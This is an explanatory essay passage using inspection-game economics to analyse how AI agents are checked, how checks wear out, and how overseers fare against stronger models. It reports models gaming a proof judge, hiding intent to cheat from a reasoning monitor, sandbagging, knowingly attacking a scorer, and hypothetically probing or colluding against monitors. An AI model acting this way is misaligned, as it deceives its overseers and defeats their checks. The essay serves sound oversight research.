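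Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the result changes if the owner can commit to an inspection rate. If she announces that she will inspect slightly more than 12.5% of actions, and the worker believes her, the worker has no reason to break the rules. But she then pays for inspections that find nothing, and after a year of clean reports she will be tempted to cut them. To help her keep the promise, a program can draw the sample, and she can commit to the draw in advance by publishing a code, as she could with her list of planted tasks.

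### What if the agent recognises an inspection?

A worker that recognises an inspection can behave well during it and violate the rule the rest of the time. Suppose it recognises half of them. The owner then needs a 12.5% inspection rate among the actions that look ordinary to the worker. If she inspects 222 of 1,000 actions, the worker recognises 111. Of the other 889 actions, 111 are inspections, which is the required 12.5%. She therefore has to inspect about 22% of all actions. If the worker recognises a share r of inspections, the general formula is

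inspection rate = 0.125 ÷ (1 − r + 0.125 × r)

| Share of inspections the worker recognises | Share of actions the owner must inspect |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 93% |

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

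These scores give rough inspection rates if the worker's suspicions follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.83 would let the worker recognise about 53% of inspections while mistaking 10% of ordinary actions for inspections, so the owner would have to inspect about 21% of actions. At the human score of 0.92, the worker would recognise about 76% of inspections, and the owner would have to inspect about 35% of actions. The worker's mistakes help the owner slightly, because the worker also behaves well when it wrongly suspects an inspection.

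Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better at spotting tests. But Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during ordinary work. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning did mention that they might be in a test. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in a test, since they were trying to fool a scorer, and they attacked anyway.

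The owner can try to make staged tests more like real work, for example by building them from old customer requests. She can also inspect real actions, chosen at random after the worker has finished them, so that the worker can't tell while acting which ones will be checked. The reviewer still has to stop actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database, before they happen.

### Should the details of a check be secret?

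Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams studied the case for secrecy in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In a stress test, a regulator uses a model to estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. If the bank knows the model, it can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, but if it doesn't, it may avoid good investments for fear of failing the test.

The second problem would arise in the maintenance service if the owner kept her standard for an acceptable repair secret. Suppose the worker gains 30 if an unusual but useful repair passes review and loses 50 if it fails. If the worker thinks the repair has a 60% chance of passing, it expects to lose 2 and won't attempt the repair. Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can solve this problem by making the test easier. If the chance of passing rises to 70%, the worker expects to gain 6. But an easier test also lets through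 more bad repairs. They find that disclosing something about the regulator's model can be better, for instance when a shortage of capital would do little harm.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers secrecy about rewards. A worker has two tasks and knows better than the owner which one they find easier. If the worker knows how much each task pays, they will concentrate on whichever pays more for their effort. The owner can instead keep the worker uncertain about which task she will reward.

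Suppose the worker has 10 units of effort and the owner will toss a coin to decide which of two tasks to pay for, at 1 per unit. Putting everything into one task earns 10 or nothing, while dividing the effort equally earns 5 for certain. A worker that dislikes risk will divide its effort. But both choices earn 5 on average, so a worker that cares only about its average reward will put everything into one task if that task is even slightly easier. Training usually pushes an agent towards a high average reward, so the coin toss may do little to make an AI agent divide its effort.

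Ederer and colleagues also let the owner choose what to reward after she has seen the results. If she saves money by paying for whichever task the worker did less of, a worker that puts everything into one task earns nothing and one that divides its effort earns 5. This works even if the worker doesn't mind risk. It also works without secrecy, because the owner could announce that she will always pay for the weaker result.

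#### How the Federal Reserve's plan ended

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis and uses them to set how much capital large banks must hold. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that it kept many of the equations and variables secret for years. According to Banking Dive, trade groups sued over the lack of a formal opportunity to comment on the models. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, also criticised the lack of "any meaningful appeals process". The two complaints are connected because a bank can't easily show that a model's result is wrong without seeing the model.

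In October 2025 the board proposed making the tests more transparent. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it approved the plan by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals. Each year the board will invite comments on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. The board expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their total.

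Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, argued that they would significantly weaken the test and that it would lose credibility. Nobody knows yet whether banks will game the published models, because the first test under the new rules is in 2027. One change may make gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the board will count the larger loss. A bank that arranges its investments to survive one shock may still do badly in the other.

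#### A public rule with a secret sample

An agent, or the firm behind it, has a reasonable claim to know any rule it could be punished under. If the owner fines a worker for breaking a secret rule, an honest worker can't avoid the fine and a guilty one learns little from it. The appeals panel also can't hear a proper argument about a rule that only one side has read.

The claim is weaker for the details of enforcement. A driver should know the speed limit but doesn't need to know where the police will be tomorrow. In the maintenance service, the owner could publish the ban on weakening tests, the penalty and the inspection rate, but keep secret which changes the auditor will reread. She would keep the benefit of randomisation, and the worker would still know what she expects.

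Deciding whether to hide the auditor's methods is harder. If the worker knows that the auditor searches for deleted test files, it can empty the files instead of deleting them. But a wrongly accused worker may need to know the method to explain the auditor's mistake. The owner could show the method to the appeals panel and the accused firm's representative, on condition that they don't pass it on. Such a promise has some force between companies because one can sue the other. Relying on it would be risky if the representative were a copy of the worker.

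### Violating a rule to test the monitor

Agents can learn about a secret check by breaking the rule and seeing what happens. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models an agent that does this. Neither the agent nor the monitor knows whether the monitor is good. A good monitor sometimes detects violations and a bad one never does, so each undetected violation makes both of them doubt more that the monitor is good.

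Suppose the worker believes there is a 16% chance that the auditor is good, and a good auditor detects 80% of violations. The chance of detection is then 12.8%. With the same gain of 10 if the violation is missed and loss of 90 if it is detected, a single violation loses the worker 2.8 on average, so the deterrence condition holds. But if the auditor misses the violation, which happens 87.2% of the time, the worker's belief that the auditor is good falls to about 3.7%, and a second violation is worth about 7.1. A plan to violate once, and again if the first violation is missed, is therefore worth −2.8 + 0.872 × 7.1, or about 3.4. A penalty that deters a worker with one opportunity may be too small for a worker with several, because the worker also learns about the auditor from the first violation.

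The monitor in this model must work to maintain its ability, and Marinovic and Szydlowski show that it can stop making that effort at two points. When everyone believes the monitor is good, the agent behaves, so the monitor catches nothing, earns no rewards and stops working to maintain its ability. As its reputation falls, the agent starts to violate the rule and the monitor resumes its effort. If it still catches nothing, it eventually gives up because it doubts its own ability. For an AI auditor, maintaining ability could mean testing and retraining it as the workers change. Planted cases help with the first problem because they give a good auditor something to catch even when every worker behaves.

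Replacing the monitor regularly also helps, because what the agent has learned about the old one is of little use against the new one. In the example, if the owner brought in a new auditor after every action, with the same 16% chance of being good, the worker would lose 2.8 on each violation and have no reason to start. Marinovic and Szydlowski also find that monitors who have served for a long time without catching anyone start to accept bribes. The new auditor has to be different from the old one, because a copy of the same model under another name would have the same weaknesses, and what the worker had learned would still apply.

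In this model, when several agents share a monitor that can punish each one individually, they break the rules less, because each would rather let the others take the risk of testing the monitor. If the monitor can punish only the whole group, they break the rules more, because each bears only part of the penalty. The first result may not carry over to copies of one AI model that work for the same firm. The firm gains from whatever any copy learns, so it doesn't need to wait for someone else's agent to take the risk. It could sacrifice one inexpensive copy to test the monitor and tell the rest what happened.

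### Can the owner repair a check before agents share the exploit?

Suppose agents take D days to find a way around a check, and the owner then takes R days to notice and repair it. If this repeats, the share of the time when the check doesn't work is

R ÷ (D + R)

If agents take 30 days to find a way past a check (D) and its owner takes 10 days to repair it (R), the check fails a quarter of the time. If agents start to share what they find and D falls to 3 days, it fails 77% of the time, and the owner has to repair it within a day to get back to a quarter. The Federal Reserve's new process, which invites public comment on model changes, would be far too slow for this. Public comment may improve the changes, though, and the delay matters less with banks because they take much longer than three days to reorganise their investments.

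Changing a check before anyone has beaten it can also help. If finding an exploit takes 30 days, switching to a different check every 20 days leaves agents too little time to find one. But agents that remember old exploits can use them as soon as an old check returns, so the owner would need a steady supply of new checks.

#### Monitors that lag behind new models

The agents being checked also change. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants for finding accidents that can happen without any single part failing. They applied these methods to an imaginary AI company, based on public documents from AI developers, where coding agents change the company's own software.

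They use the term "model swap discontinuity" for the gap that opens when a company installs a new model while its monitor is still calibrated to the old one. Suppose the auditor in the maintenance service caught 80% of the old worker's violations but catches only 40% of the new one's. The owner has to double her inspection rate to 25% to keep the same deterrent, but she may not yet know that she needs to.

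Carlucci and colleagues propose that when a model outgrows its safeguards, the company should detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do. The owner could apply this by giving each new worker only minor repairs until the auditor has found enough planted faults in that worker's logs. That would delay the benefits of the new model, and she might lose customers to a competitor who doesn't wait.

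The monitor may also report problems late. Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their agents' sessions after they end, so a change may already be part of the company's software by the time the monitor reports a problem. Carlucci and colleagues give a related example in which staff correctly decide to shut an agent down, but approval takes so long that the damage is already done.

Checks can also weaken gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to access limits accumulate and how staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision may be sensible, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressure to get work done. Removing a rule because it has never caught anything is particularly risky. By the logic of the inspection game, a rule that deters every violation has none to catch, so its record looks the same as that of a useless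 rule. Planting a violation would show whether the rule can detect one.

Someone also needs to be responsible for repairing the checks. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe limits on access and on the commands an agent may run, but not who keeps the policies behind these limits up to date. The documents name someone who can extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. The companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it publicly. The analysis did not involve observing any company at work, and one of its methods assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls. An agent trying to evade them would have a reason to act soon after a model swap.

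### How MiniMax rebuilt a check that its model had gamed

The AI company MiniMax trains models to write mathematical proofs, using scores from other models as the training reward. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that during work on its M2 models, the company used a fairly simple judge that scored each proof against a marking scheme. The scores kept rising, but the share of proofs that scored well in training and badly with an independent scorer also rose, from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

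The model had learned which features the judge rewarded. Its proofs nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70–80% of them came to include features such as numbered steps and a section headed "Verification". It also covered gaps at difficult steps with phrases such as "it can be shown". These changes were gradual, so there was no single moment when the check stopped working.

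For its M3 models, MiniMax built a check with four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to obviously abnormal answers, such as extremely long ones.
2. A model rewrites each proof in a standard format, so that its style matters less.
3. Three differently configured judges score the proof. They use two different models, and some have the marking scheme while others have to find errors without it.
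4. The proof receives the lowest of the scores.

The new check directly targets the exploits from the M2 period. The rules and the standard format counter exploits based on length and style, and the judges without a marking scheme make it harder to succeed by copying the scheme's wording. MiniMax aimed to accept as few wrong proofs as possible, even if that meant rejecting more correct ones. The check also slows training noticeably.

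*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 then scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal in the human contest, using a search that generates many proofs, repairs them and chooses one. This is good evidence that the model learned some mathematics, but only indirect evidence about the check, because MiniMax changed much else at the same time and its account doesn't include a figure for M3 to compare with the 8.0%.

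#### Do more rules help?

Taking the lowest score has the same advantage as paying for the weaker of two results, because an agent that has learned to please one judge gains nothing unless it pleases the others too. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks, because any one check may overlook a subtle error. If each check independently had a 30% chance of finding the error, at least one of the eight would find it 94% of the time. But if each check also rejected 5% of correct proofs, the eight together would reject about 34% of them. An owner who pays for every rejected repair may not be able to afford so many false rejections.

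Extra checks from the same source add much less. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a program chose among 64 candidate solutions to a coding problem by running tests that a model had written. When the model had started from a false premise about the problem, the extra tests repeated the same misunderstanding. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change the rate of wrong choices on one set of problems and lowered it by only about 2.6 percentage points on another.

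Adding a rule that a repair must satisfy along with all the old ones can only reduce the number of ways to pass, but adding an exception or an alternative way to pass gives agents more to exploit. If each exception independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that agents can use, a rulebook with 50 exceptions has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Real rulebooks mix strict rules and exceptions, often because somebody added an exception after a strict rule rejected too much honest work. Even a strict rule adds software that agents can attack. For example, the model that rewrites proofs in a standard format might repair a faulty one, and the judges would then score a better proof than the one the agent wrote.

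### Why does a check wear out when it becomes a reward?

MiniMax found the problem with its M2 judge through a scorer that was not used in training. The judge became less reliable because training makes a model do more of whatever earned a reward, including behaviour the judge rewarded by mistake.

Suppose honest repairs pass the reviewer half the time, a trick always passes, and the worker starts by using the trick in 1% of its repairs. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of tricks to honest repairs doubles every round. After seven rounds, the worker uses the trick 56% of the time. The pass rate has risen from about 50% to 78%, but the share of sound repairs has fallen from about 50% to 22%. Real training would also improve the worker's honest repairs, which might slow the decline, but the trick keeps its advantage until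 honest repairs always pass.

If the owner had a separate check that never affected the worker's rewards, training wouldn't favour tricks that beat it, except by accident. She could use it to see whether the rising pass rate reflected better work, but only if its weaknesses differed from the reviewer's. MiniMax later trained a model to judge proofs by copying the four-layer check's verdicts, and such a model will probably repeat some of that check's mistakes.

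A separate check also becomes less reliable if the owner acts on it too directly. If she trains ten versions of the worker and keeps the one that does best on the check, she selects for luck and perhaps for ways around it. If the check exposes a trick and she then penalises whatever it flags, the check becomes part of the reward. She can still use it to decide when to stop training, when to return to an earlier version, or which kind of fault to fix by other means. Each of these decisions makes the check a little less independent, so she will need to replace it from time to time.

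The reasoning a model writes for itself is the clearest example of a check worth protecting. In METR's tests, auditors caught more sandbagging when they could read this reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention to do so.

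OpenAI stated in September 2026 that graders do not see its models' written reasoning. That removes the direct pressure on a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and learning to present one well may change how it presents the other. A drawback of the policy is that a developer who sees a model plan to cheat can't simply train the plan away and has to find its cause.

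### What happens when the overseer is the weaker model?

Everything so far assumes that an inspection has a good chance of detecting a violation. That chance may fall as the agents become more capable than their checkers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other, and rated each model's skill at playing each side. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers.

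The ratings use the Elo system from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game therefore wins once in 11 games. A 400-point gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, depending on how much general ability helps each side.

| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
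|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Put a hidden fault into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, while an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games, so Debate's much better result is not directly comparable with theirs.

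The code game is the closest to the maintenance service, and its detailed results are more encouraging than the 10% figure. Stronger models won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. However, Engels and colleagues note that the faults in the game were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

These estimates come from lines fitted to the results of models from 2025 and earlier, and the deceptive models had been told to deceive. The estimates also depend on Chatbot Arena, which measures what people like as well as what models can do. Oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew, and that trend is probably more reliable than the percentages.

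One response is to oversee in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance overall. In calculations by Engels and colleagues, several steps often worked better than a single large one, but a single step seemed best where the opponent had the advantage even against an overseer of equal general ability.

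The owner also has to inspect more often when the reviewer is weaker. At an 80% detection rate, she had to inspect 12.5% of actions. At 20% she would have to inspect half of them, and at 10% all of them. At 5%, even inspecting everything would deter the worker only if the penalty for being caught were at least 190 instead of 90. Rather than raise the penalty, the owner could give the reviewer advantages that don't require it to be the better programmer. For example, the reviewer could run the repaired program on inputs the worker has never seen, or refuse any change too complicated for it to follow.
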